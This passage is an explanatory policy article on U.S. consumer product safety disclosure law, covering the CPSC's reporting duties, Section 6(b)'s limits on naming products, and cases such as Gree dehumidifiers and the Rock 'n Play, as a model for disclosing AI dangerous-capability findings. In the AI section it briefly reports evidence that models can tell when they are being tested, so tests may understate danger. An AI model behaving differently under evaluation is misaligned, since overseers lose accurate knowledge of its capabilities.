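# Consumer product safety disclosure law as a precedent for AI risk findings

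## What is a safety finding, and why does it matter who sees it?

In the United States, consumer product safety disclosure law requires companies to report dangers in their products to a government agency, and determines how much of that information the public learns. Three federal agencies administer the best-known rules: the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for household goods, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars. Policy researchers have begun to look to these rules as models for artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers now test their systems for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, and must then decide whom to tell about the results.

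In all of these fields the maker usually learns of a danger first, because it receives the complaints and runs the tests. In the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), the U.S. Congress gave this imbalance as a reason for legislating, finding that products were complex and that users often could not anticipate the risks or protect themselves. But the maker has reasons to keep quiet, since a warning reduces sales, a recall is even more expensive, and an admission may be used in a lawsuit. Some reasons for caution are legitimate, because a first complaint may be mistaken and a false alarm hurts a sound product. Buyers who knew of the danger could stop using the product, and regulators who knew could act. Bystanders are also exposed to the danger, though they never chose the product.

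### The basic terms, in one dehumidifier

Gree USA, a California importer, sold dehumidifiers made in China by a related company, Gree Zhuhai. According to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*, Gree USA's two top executives, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, knew by September 2012 that customers had complained of fires and that tests had shown defects. They also knew they had to tell the CPSC immediately, but they said nothing for at least six months and kept selling the dehumidifiers. The first recall came in September 2013, according to California Insider's *Former California Executives Sentenced for Selling Faulty Dehumidifiers*, and a later recall notice linked the machines to about 450 fires and $19 million in property damage.

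The hazard in this case was fire. A hazard is a way a product can hurt someone, and even a gas stove that works perfectly has one. The defect was the fault that made these particular machines prone to catch fire. More generally, a defect is a fault in a product's design, manufacture, performance or warnings that can trigger legal duties to report and remedy it. The CPSC (2004) starts from the dictionary definition of a defect as "a fault, flaw, or irregularity" that makes a thing weak or inadequate, and the agency has kept that wording since.

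Each fire was an incident, an event in which a product caused harm or came close to it. A machine that smoked until its owner pulled the plug would also count. The FDA uses the term "adverse event" for a harmful event that followed the use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused it. If dehumidifiers were medical devices, a fire in a room where one was running would be an adverse event even before anyone knew whether the machine or the wiring started it. A recall is a remedy for products already sold, such as a repair, refund, replacement or software update, with notice to owners.

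A jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of conspiracy and failure to report, and acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced them to 40 and 38 months in prison. She said they had put their own finances above consumer safety, Courthouse News reported. Both men appealed, according to the law firm Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The three Gree companies had already agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution.

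In a similar, later case, Royal Sovereign imported and sold more than 33,000 air conditioners between 2008 and 2014. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) links a reportedly faulty drain motor to more than 40 fires and one death. The company pleaded guilty to wilful failure to report and was fined $8 million, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). The two prosecutions show that some companies hide what they know even after learning of fires and when the law requires them to report, although two cases cannot show how often this happens.

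### A finding with no victim yet

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that an AI model can do, or substantially help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, whether or not harm has occurred. Developers often get these results before releasing a model, and often publish some of them in a "system card", a document describing the model's tests and safeguards.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes several safety findings from the spring of that year. OpenAI wrote that some of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that versions due within months might reach the critical level. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule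 out that the model needed them.

Each of these results is a claim about what someone could do with the model, not a report of an injury or even a near miss. The evidence for such claims can overstate or understate the danger. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation methods nascent and ad hoc. A good score on an exam written for humans may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. They also cite evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, in which case the test may understate the danger.

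Product law is closer to AI risk findings than the fires suggest. The Gree executives had test results as well as complaints, and their duty to report did not depend on a house burning down. AI findings differ in that the danger can come from a model doing what its user asked, such as solving a virology problem, rather than from a failure like a dehumidifier catching fire in a laboratory. It is hard to say whether the law could treat that success as a defect.

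Product and AI warnings also differ in who can act on them. The owner of a defective dehumidifier can unplug it, so notifying owners prevents much of the harm. When an AI model has a dangerous capability, the people at risk may not be users, and the user may be the attacker. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of an AI system's society-wide effects once it is widely used. A detailed public warning could also show attackers how to cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks without harming security, but that anyone who finds a specific vulnerability should first tell the companies able to fix it.

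### Four steps that every regime must settle

Any system for reporting dangers has to answer four questions, and the dehumidifiers illustrate each.

1. What triggers a report? Companies must go to the CPSC once they hold information that reasonably supports one of two conclusions: that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This event or state of knowledge is the reporting trigger.
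2. Who receives it? The report, known as a Section 15(b) report after the relevant part of the Act, goes to the CPSC. Customers do not get a copy.
3. What does the public learn? The agency has the report, but another provision of the same Act, Section 6(b), restricts what it may say about an identifiable company's product.
4. What remedy follows? For Gree it was a series of recalls. They did not reach everyone: in 2023 the CPSC was still telling owners to stop using recalled units and said that four deaths might be tied to them, as links in the Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* show.

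Lawmakers can set the rules for each step separately, so a strict rule at one step does not guarantee a strict rule at the next. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, takes reports of safety problems in confidence, on the theory that people will report more if they do not fear exposure. By contrast, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories about AI incidents and shows them to anyone, but no company has to report to it and an entry does not trigger a remedy.

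### Which agency covers what

Congress defined "consumer product" broadly, as an article made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise, and then carved out whole categories that other agencies regulate. The CPSC keeps a guide to the resulting borders. Its entries for the three agencies come down to this:

| Agency | Main products | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
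| CPSC | Household goods such as coffee makers, toys and lawn mowers; consumer fireworks; off-road vehicles | See the rows below |
| FDA | Drugs, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, food, tobacco | The CPSC covers child-resistant drug packaging and may share some products for children |
| NHTSA | Cars, trucks, motorcycles, car seats | The CPSC may share car seats |

The guide has no entry for AI models.

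The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, also applies to all three agencies. Castellano warns in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* that when a company reports a danger, rivals and journalists may ask for the file. The company's main protection is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, courts generally treated information that a company had to submit as confidential if releasing it would either make it harder for the government to get such information again or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually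 keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Justice's guidance, tells agencies to consider both conditions and adds that a company loses the claim if the agency gave notice that it would publish the information. An agency that wants to release safety reports would therefore do well to announce this before it receives them.

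### What the California report borrows

Policy writers already compare AI with older safety regimes, and the California report is a prominent example. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li led the work and published it in June 2025, without taking a side on any bill.

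Bommasani and colleagues begin their case for disclosure with tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public the companies stressed doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Litigation eventually brought out the companies' internal documents and ended in a 1998 settlement, with estimated payments of $200 billion or more over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies, but they argue that AI developers, too, know more about the risks of their product than anyone else. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for their models' effects in use.

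Tobacco is an odd example of consumer product regulation, though, because Congress excluded it from the Consumer Product Safety Act. The episode shows what can happen without a duty to disclose, but it gives little guidance on how to write one.

That guidance comes from adverse-event reporting, Bommasani and colleagues' general name for systems that collect reports of harm after a product is in use. They cite vaccine reactions, vehicle defects, aircraft incidents and cyberattacks, and draw four design questions from them: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the report. The questions do not cover remedies. They see reporting mainly as a way for regulators to learn, and expect existing agencies to act on the results under their current powers.

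They hope such a system would reveal harms nobody had thought to look for, since a regulator can define a reportable event by its damage without listing every cause in advance. They also expect companies to fix problems earlier and coordinate better with government. They count low cost as a benefit too. That is harder to reconcile with an estimate they cite, which puts the cost of a federal cyber-incident scheme in the billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the savings would probably exceed it.

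They also draw warnings from the older systems. Compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. They advise starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, because criteria that are too broad bury the useful reports. They also recommend that developers be required to report and that users be allowed to do so voluntarily. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view after reviewing incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET would add a reporting channel for journalists and the public, and an independent board to investigate serious incidents, as in transport.

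Bommasani and colleagues would send the reports to agencies with expertise in the relevant field, in confidence where they contain proprietary information, and let those agencies share anonymised lessons with other developers. They also want more openness about tests before release, because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to spot harm.

This division matters for dangerous-capability findings because an adverse-event system starts from harm or some other bad outcome, so a worrying test result on an unreleased model would not trigger a report. Bommasani and colleagues treat such results separately, as a matter of transparency. They connect the two by suggesting that a developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary might earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting.

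The exchange looks doubtful because a developer with the exemption could stop reporting incidents after release. Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, who also worked on the California report, argue in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a 2025 Stanford HAI brief, that the most serious risks of advanced systems often appear only at that stage, and that testing beforehand cannot fully anticipate them.

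## What must the CPSC do before it names a dangerous product?

Before the CPSC tells the public that a particular company's product is dangerous, Section 6(b) generally requires the agency to show the company what it plans to disclose, wait at least 15 days, and take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate. If the company submitted the information in a Section 15(b) report, the agency usually cannot disclose it unless the company agrees or the agency takes a formal step against the product.

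### The company's duty to report

The U.S. Code requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the CPSC if a product has a hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk. They must do the same if it fails to comply with a consumer product safety rule, with a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied, or with any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces.

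A company does not have to report a problem if it actually knows that the CPSC already has adequate information about it. A retailer that assumes the manufacturer has reported is not exempt.

In practice "immediately" means within 24 hours, and Retail & Consumer Products Law advises companies to decide in advance who will track incidents, judge whether they are reportable and file the report. The 24 hours begin when the company has reportable information, which may be some time after the first complaint. A company can look into a complaint before deciding whether it must report, but the duty to report arises even if the company cannot identify a specific defect or root cause, as Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) explains. CPSC staff evaluate the reports and find that many need no corrective action.

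It is often hard to say exactly when a company knew enough to report. Daikin, which makes combined air conditioners and heat pumps, received warranty claims and reports of fires between 2017 and 2023. The CPSC alleged that the company had reportable information by December 2019, according to the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on Daikin's $8.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

Companies that knowingly fail to report face civil penalties. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, and required the CPSC to adjust both figures for inflation every five years. The CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) raised them to $120,000 and $17.15 million starting in January 2022, and the next adjustment is due in December 2026. Penalties near the maximum are no longer rare. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* counts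 at least five above $15 million since 2023.

In August 2026 Johnson Health Tech Trading, a treadmill company in Wisconsin, agreed to pay $16.875 million to settle CPSC charges that it had failed to report a hazard immediately, as the law required. According to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), the company received at least 874 reports between March 2018 and October 2022 of treadmills that stopped or changed speed unexpectedly, and at least 71 of the reports involved injuries. The agency said the company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard, but incidents continued. A company that improves its new units still has to report the danger in the ones it has already sold. The recall came in October 2022, almost four years before the penalty. The company had also paid two earlier penalties for similar failures, according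 to the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

The penalty ceiling covers a whole series of related violations, so it does not rise the longer a company fails to report. Some members of Congress think it is too low. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) argues that heavier penalties would lead companies to invest more in safety, and the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced a matching House bill. Wilful violations can also lead to prosecution, as they did for Gree's executives and for Royal Sovereign. Royal Sovereign had already paid a civil penalty of $16.025 million, then the maximum. It admitted understating the number of fires to the CPSC, and according to Retail & Consumer Products Law, it reported two when it allegedly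 knew of at least 16.

### What Section 6(b) requires, paragraph by paragraph

The current text of Section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, covers the Commission, its members, and any employee or agent speaking in an official capacity, so it applies to a commissioner's speech as well as a press release. The company can warn its own customers at any time.

Paragraph (1)'s notice, comment and accuracy requirements apply when the public could "ascertain readily" the identity of the manufacturer or private labeler (a company that sells goods under its own brand). A warning about one brand's heater would identify a company, unlike a general warning about portable heaters.

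In an example from the CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), the agency could announce that its public database had received 15 reports of harm involving "Manufacturer ABC's lamp" without notifying the company, because Congress exempted complaints on the database from Section 6(b). If the announcement also told people to stop using the lamp because of a hazard, the agency would have to notify the company first. The agency can therefore publish the number of complaints sooner than its own advice, even though the advice would probably be more useful to someone who owns the lamp.

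When paragraph (1) applies, the CPSC must, as far as practicable, send the company a summary of the information at least 15 days before disclosing it and give the company a reasonable opportunity to comment. If the company asks, the CPSC must publish the comments, or a summary of them, with the information it discloses. The CPSC can shorten the 15 days by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires less notice.

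The agency must also take reasonable steps to assure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances and reasonably related to the purposes of the Act. On its face, this is a duty to check carefully. The agency does not have to prove that the product is defective before it discloses the information.

Under paragraph (2), if a company claims that a document is inaccurate but the CPSC disagrees and still wants to release it, the agency must tell the company and wait at least five more days. The CPSC can shorten this period too if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it.

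Paragraph (3) lets the company sue in federal district court before the release date to block the disclosure. The court may block it if the CPSC has failed to take the reasonable steps that paragraph (1) requires. If the CPSC decides that public health and safety require a quick ruling, it can request one, and the court must then grant or deny the injunction within 30 days of the request.

Section 6(a), which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, has a similar procedure but makes it easier for a company to delay disclosure. A company can mark documents as confidential, and if the CPSC disagrees, it must give at least 10 days' notice before releasing them. If the company then sues and asks for a stay, the CPSC must hold the documents until the court rules on that request. Section 6(b) has no automatic hold, so a company that disputes only the accuracy of a warning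 needs an injunction to stop the CPSC from releasing it.

**Paragraph (4): exceptions.** Paragraphs (1) to (3) do not apply in these situations:

- The CPSC has gone to court over a product as imminently hazardous.
- It has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule or another provision that it enforces.
- The information comes from, or concerns, a rulemaking or another administrative or judicial proceeding under the Act.

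Under the exception for violations, the CPSC can skip the 15-day wait when it names a heater that fails a mandatory standard. But if a heater has a dangerous fault that no rule covers, the agency normally has to go through the whole procedure, even though the fault may be just as likely to start a fire.

**Paragraphs (6) to (8)** cover accuracy and correction. When the CPSC initiates a disclosure about a product's safety, it must have procedures to ensure that the information is accurate and not misleading, even if no company is identifiable. If it finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in an equivalent manner. The retraction requirement also covers distributors and retailers, who have no right to advance notice under paragraph (1). If the agency publicly starts a rulemaking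 or a case and later drops it, it must publicize that decision in a similar way.

The law favours speed when the CPSC is warning manufacturers rather than the public. Section 6(c) requires the agency to tell manufacturers, as far as practicable, about any significant risk of injury associated with their products.

### The stricter bar on company reports

Paragraph (5) deals with information that companies submit under Section 15(b). Giving the company 15 days' notice is not enough to release it. One of four conditions must also hold:

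- **A complaint.** The CPSC has issued a formal complaint alleging that the product presents a substantial product hazard.
- **A settlement.** Instead of pursuing such a case, the CPSC has accepted a written agreement on a remedy.
- **Consent.** The company that submitted the information agrees to its disclosure.
- **A public health finding.** The Commission publishes a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure with less notice than paragraph (1) demands.

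A settlement and consent both depend on the company's cooperation. If the company refuses, the agency's remaining options are to start a formal case or make an emergency finding.

The bar also does not apply if the CPSC has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a rule or provision it enforces, or if the information concerns a judicial proceeding. These exceptions are narrower than those in paragraph (4). A rulemaking, for example, exempts the agency from the ordinary notice procedure but not from the bar on disclosing companies' reports.

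As worded, the bar in paragraph (5) applies to what the company submitted. If a fire department separately tells the CPSC about the same fault, the agency can apparently use that account under the ordinary 15-day procedure. Congress can see more than the public because nothing in the Act allows the CPSC to withhold information from the committees that oversee it.

### A space heater, from first complaint to public warning

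Suppose Northfold, an invented company, sells a portable heater under its own name. The heater meets every mandatory standard, but its plug can overheat. A fire department sends the CPSC an account of one fire, and the agency's engineers reproduce the fault in a heater they bought from a shop. The dates below assume that everyone acts quickly and that Northfold does not agree to have its report disclosed.

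| Date in 2027 | Without a public health finding | With a public health finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A customer tells Northfold that a plug melted and burned a carpet | The same |
| 11 March | Northfold tests returned heaters and sees their plugs overheat; the 24 hours begin | The same |
| 12 March | Northfold files its Section 15(b) report | The same |
| 15 March | The CPSC sends Northfold a summary of a warning that relies only on the fire department's account and the agency's own tests | The Commission publishes the finding and gives Northfold one day's notice |
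| 16 March | Northfold prepares its comments | **The CPSC can warn the public, and can use Northfold's report** |
| 24 March | Northfold objects that the agency tested a damaged heater | |
| 25 March | The CPSC rejects the objection and tells Northfold that it will publish in five days | |
| 30 March | **The CPSC can warn the public, but cannot disclose Northfold's report** | |

The finding lets the Commission issue the warning two weeks earlier. This timeline assumes one day's notice, because the Act sets no minimum once the Commission has made its finding. In an extreme case, the Commission might give a few hours' notice and issue the warning on 12 March, the day the report arrived. It would still need to take reasonable steps to check its facts, so the timing could depend more on how fast its engineers work than on the notice period.

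Northfold could try to delay the 30 March warning by suing on 29 March. If the CPSC asked for an expedited decision that day, the court would have to rule by 28 April. Unless the court stopped it, the CPSC could lawfully publish the warning in the meantime, although it might prefer to wait.

The gap is much larger if the fire department never writes to the CPSC and Northfold's report is the agency's only information. The 15-day procedure is then not enough by itself. Without a finding, the CPSC must persuade Northfold to consent or settle, or else prepare a formal complaint. If the complaint took until 1 June to prepare, the CPSC could publish a warning that day at the earliest, 11 weeks later than with the finding. It would not have to give notice first, because a complaint starts an adjudicatory proceeding, which is exempt from the notice procedure. The CPSC has no fixed deadline for filing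 a complaint.

Northfold itself could have told its customers to unplug the heaters on 1 March.

A company that wanted to stop a warning today might also argue that the public health finding behind it was made without lawful authority. The Act gives the power to "the Commission", which is meant to have several members. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*, Feldman and a colleague voted to delegate nearly all of the Commission's authority to its chairman to try to deal with the loss of a quorum. The colleague left in August 2025. By spring 2026 no court had ruled on whether the delegation was lawful.

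### How the rule took shape

The 1972 Act already required the agency to give notice, take reasonable steps to assure accuracy, and retract inaccurate statements, but the notice period was 30 days. Companies did not yet have the extra notice after an objection, the specific right to sue under Section 6(b), or the separate bar on disclosing their reports.

In 1974, in its early years, the CPSC proposed that disclosure of its records would be "the rule, not the exception", and that staff would try to answer requests for documents within 10 days. It planned to keep accident investigation reports available, but to leave out the names of victims and their doctors unless they gave permission.

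That approach depended partly on whether Section 6(b) applied to FOIA responses, which may contain only a consumer's letter rather than a statement by the agency. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Section 6(b)(1) covers FOIA disclosures. The agency therefore had to give 30 days' notice and check accuracy before it released a file that identified a manufacturer, even if it had no plan to issue a warning. That notice period was hard to reconcile with FOIA's 10-day deadline for a reply.

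Congress added to companies' protections the following year. The 1981 amendments, set out in the notes to the U.S. Code, gave companies the right to sue and the right to further notice after an objection, which at that time was 10 days. They also required the CPSC to publish a company's comments on request, and extended the duty to retract to statements about the safety of a whole class of products. Most importantly, they barred the agency from disclosing Section 15(b) reports. At first, it could disclose a report only if there was a complaint, a settlement or the company's consent. An emergency finding let the agency shorten the ordinary notice period, but did not let it disclose a company's report.

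The CPSC issued its detailed regulation on Section 6(b) in 1983. The statute then stayed much the same until the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made disclosure easier in several ways:

| Step | After 1981 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the company | 30 days | 15 days |
| Further notice after an objection | 10 days | 5 days |
| Finding that notice should be shorter | The CPSC had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | The CPSC must publish it, but not necessarily there |
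| Exception for violations | Acts that the Consumer Product Safety Act prohibits | Any safety rule or provision that the CPSC enforces |
| Court challenge | No special deadline | A ruling within 30 days if the CPSC asks for expedited treatment |
| Public health finding as a way to disclose a company's report | Not available | Available |

Under the 1981 rules, the ordinary warning about Northfold's heater could not have appeared before 14 April. The shorter notice was arguably a smaller change than the new use for public health findings, which let the CPSC disclose an uncooperative company's report without first bringing a case.

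The CPSC updated its regulation to match later in 2008, and in 2014 it proposed loosening the regulation further. It wanted to account for the internet, reduce its backlog of FOIA requests, and remove requirements that the regulation had added beyond what Congress had written. The proposal would have excluded three kinds of information from the notice procedure: complaints posted on the public database, information already available to the public, and, with some exceptions, information substantially the same as an earlier lawful disclosure.

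Seven consumer groups supported the changes, though they still saw Section 6(b) as an obstacle to quick warnings. Trade associations and one company objected. Some argued that a news story can be wrong or biased, and that readers may assume the government has verified it if the CPSC repeats it. Industry commenters also warned that some changes could discourage companies from cooperating with the agency. The objection about news stories has some merit, because a weak claim can look stronger when a government agency repeats it. The argument about cooperation is weaker for Section 15(b) reports, because the proposal kept their statutory protection.

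The CPSC revised the proposal in February 2023 and received more than 100 comments, about 85 of them from individuals. Some were form letters calling for Section 6(b) to be repealed, which only Congress could do. The agency took no further action for two and a half years.

On 28 August 2025 the CPSC withdrew both versions of the proposal. In its withdrawal notice, the agency gave the lack of action since 2023 as the reason, without explaining why it had not acted. It added that it had developed other ways to inform the public while complying with Section 6(b), and that it does not regard the section as a bar to disclosing information about specific products. The notice records a unanimous vote on 23 August, the same month the Commission was reduced to a single member. In a separate announcement, the CPSC listed the proposal among several pending rules it did not intend to finish, including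 one on table saw injuries. The 1983 regulation, with its 2008 amendments, remains in force.

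## Has Section 6(b) encouraged reporting or delayed warnings?

Section 6(b) helped delay at least one warning about a product linked to dozens of infant deaths. Its defenders say it also leads companies to send the CPSC reports they would otherwise hold back, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Defenders and critics also disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the law, because the CPSC has had a quick way to warn the public since 2008 but for years issued few warnings that companies opposed.

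### The case for confidentiality

Companies must report early, often well before anyone has proved a defect. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)*, a law firm's defence of the section, describes the intended attitude as "if in doubt, report". Many CPSC investigations then find no hazard. Mintz expects that companies would disclose and cooperate less if the agency published such reports as they came in. A company that feared publicity could, for example, read its duty narrowly and wait for firmer evidence.

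Defenders of Section 6(b) also argue that it guards against false alarms. FOIA's exemptions protect trade secrets and personal details but do not stop an agency from releasing inaccurate information. Mintz says that mistaken disclosures by federal agencies, including the CPSC, have destroyed the market for a product and endangered companies, especially small ones, though it names none. Congress added the 1981 protections after complaints that the CPSC was "regulating by press release".

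Critics often point out that NHTSA manages without a rule like Section 6(b). The industry lawyer Gentine (2019), in *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information*, replies that carmakers must notify NHTSA only after they have identified a safety defect, while the CPSC also receives reports of suspected problems that may prove unfounded. He adds that the Supreme Court, in *GTE Sylvania*, saw Section 6(b) as a counterweight to the CPSC's unusual power to collect information. His comparison leaves out the early warning data that carmakers send NHTSA before anyone has identified a defect. But NHTSA keeps some of that data confidential, so the example of the car industry may still support his broader point that early reporting and secrecy tend to go together.

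Mintz and Gentine both deny that the section silences the agency. Gentine notes that the CPSC can sue to force a recall, shorten the notice period and issue its own warning, or discuss a type of product without naming a brand. Companies rarely go to court to block a disclosure, and Mintz points out that a lawsuit would tend to expose the information the company wants to hide. When a warning comes late, Mintz blames the agency's investigations or its management.

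### The case for repeal

The consumer groups Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America want Congress to repeal Section 6(b). Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* argues that the section gives manufacturers "an effective veto" over what the agency releases. This overstates the law, since the CPSC can publish most information over a company's objection. The claim is closer to the truth for information from a Section 15(b) report.

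The groups' better argument is that Section 6(b) leads to bargaining over disclosures. Consumer Reports (2023) told the CPSC that the threat of a lawsuit had turned disclosure into a slow and expensive process between the agency and the company. Gentine, writing from the companies' side, says that those that dislike a disclosure usually try to negotiate a more agreeable version. A rule can therefore delay and soften warnings even if companies almost never sue under it.

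Consumer Reports gives IKEA's Malm dresser as an example. It says the CPSC and IKEA knew of at least two deaths while Section 6(b) kept the agency largely silent, pending IKEA's approval of any message. It also quotes Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, as saying that "[p]eople die because of Section 6(b)."

Neither side has good numbers on the section's effect. Consumer Reports says the public cannot know the full effect because the section hides the relevant information. Two former commissioners, David Pittle and Robert Adler, proposed that the CPSC publish a yearly account of the time and money it spends on Section 6(b), and the Consumer Federation of America (2023) supported the proposal. They wanted this requirement in the regulation the CPSC was then revising, but the agency dropped the revision in 2025.

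The defenders' main claim is that secrecy produces more and earlier reports, but Mintz and Gentine offer no data for it. One test would be to compare companies' reporting before and after 1981, when Congress first barred the CPSC from disclosing their reports, though the result would be hard to interpret if penalties and enforcement also changed over those years. Individual cases are weaker evidence, but they show how the rule worked when a warning mattered.

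### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, owned by the toy company Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, and the company marketed it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians recommended a flat, firm surface. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report based on company documents and interviews, found that Fisher-Price had no research showing that babies could safely sleep at an angle. In 2011 Canada barred the company from marketing the product as a sleeper.

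The CPSC and Fisher-Price both knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012, but the agency first raised concerns with the company in February 2018. Section 6(b) restricts what the CPSC tells the public but leaves the agency free to question a manufacturer, so it does not explain the six-year delay.

On 16 February 2018 Fisher-Price gave the CPSC a full report that listed 14 deaths and denied that the product had caused any of them. The agency's own count had reached 17 that day, and a compliance official wrote that when the commissioners saw it, "they are going to flip". In April the company presented an analysis by the consulting firm Exponent that put the risk of death in a Rock 'n Play below the risk in a crib. The CPSC's compliance director, Robert Kaye, told the committee that the agency rejected the comparison. Exponent had relied on sales figures, which missed cribs handed down or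 bought second-hand and so made the risk per crib look higher than it was.

On 31 May 2018 the CPSC warned that babies had died in "inclined sleep products". It did not name the Rock 'n Play, an omission the committee attributes to Section 6(b). But the alert told parents to use the restraints and did not tell them to stop using the sleepers. Naming the brand would not have changed that advice, though it would have let parents who owned a Rock 'n Play consider the deaths and decide for themselves whether to keep using it.

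The CPSC thought it still lacked the data to decide whether the sleeper was a substantial hazard. It hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to do a $248,000 study of whether sleeping at an incline made babies more likely to roll over and suffocate. In her final report in September 2019, she concluded that none of the inclined products her team tested was safe for infant sleep.

By then a mistake had brought the matter to a head. CPSC staff had sent Consumer Reports data on deaths and injuries without removing the names of companies and products. Consumer Reports tied at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play, and on 1 April 2019 it asked the CPSC for comment. Events then moved quickly, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform:

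- **1 April:** The CPSC told Fisher-Price that it would issue a warning, and gave the company 24 hours to comment instead of 15 days.
- **4 April:** Fisher-Price offered a recall that would stop sales but send existing owners only a new warning label. The CPSC wanted a refund option.
- **5 April:** The CPSC named the Rock 'n Play and told parents to stop using it once a baby was three months old or could roll over. It mentioned 10 deaths since 2015.
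- **12 April:** Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers. The announcement cited more than 30 deaths.

The first warning to name the product came 413 days after Fisher-Price's full report. Robert Kaye told the committee that the agency acted because of early results from Mannen's study, further deaths, and the accidental disclosure. The committee's staff considered the disclosure the most important reason, and wrote that neither the CPSC nor the company had been planning a recall before it.

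The staff also wrote that the CPSC could not have released anything about the deaths without costly litigation or administrative proceedings. That overstates the legal barrier, since the Commission could have made a public health finding at any time. It shortened the notice on public health grounds in April 2019, and the warning was out within four days. So Mintz has a point that the agency itself was slow. But the CPSC hesitated because its evidence was incomplete, and Section 6(b) makes it harder to speak on incomplete evidence. Without the section, the agency could have published the number of deaths in early 2018, along with Fisher-Price's explanation of them, while it waited for the study. The law seems to be one of several causes of the delay, and a significant one.

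The case is weaker evidence on whether Section 6(b) encourages candour. Fisher-Price did describe the deaths to the CPSC in confidence, but it had a legal duty to report, and the agency already had most of the cases.

Deaths continued after the recall. In a 2020 survey of licensed childcare facilities in three states, one in ten of those caring for babies under one year old still used inclined sleepers. By 2023, according to the Consumer Federation of America, 100 deaths had been tied to the Rock 'n Play, including at least eight after the recall.

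The disclosure to Consumer Reports was part of a larger breach. The CPSC (2019) found that since 2017 its staff had improperly released information on about 11,000 manufacturers, and that three batches had gone to Consumer Reports. Most of the information summarized incidents and investigations, and the agency had already sent the underlying documents to the manufacturers. It asked recipients to return or destroy the data. Almost all agreed, but Consumer Reports refused. The CPSC now sends requests for such information through its FOIA office, where staff check them twice.

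### The Peloton Tread+

The CPSC moved much faster two years later. Peloton, an exercise equipment company, sold a treadmill called the Tread+ that could pull children, pets and objects under its rear. On 3 March 2021 a six-year-old died this way, WHIO reported. Peloton announced the death later that month, and the CPSC said it was investigating.

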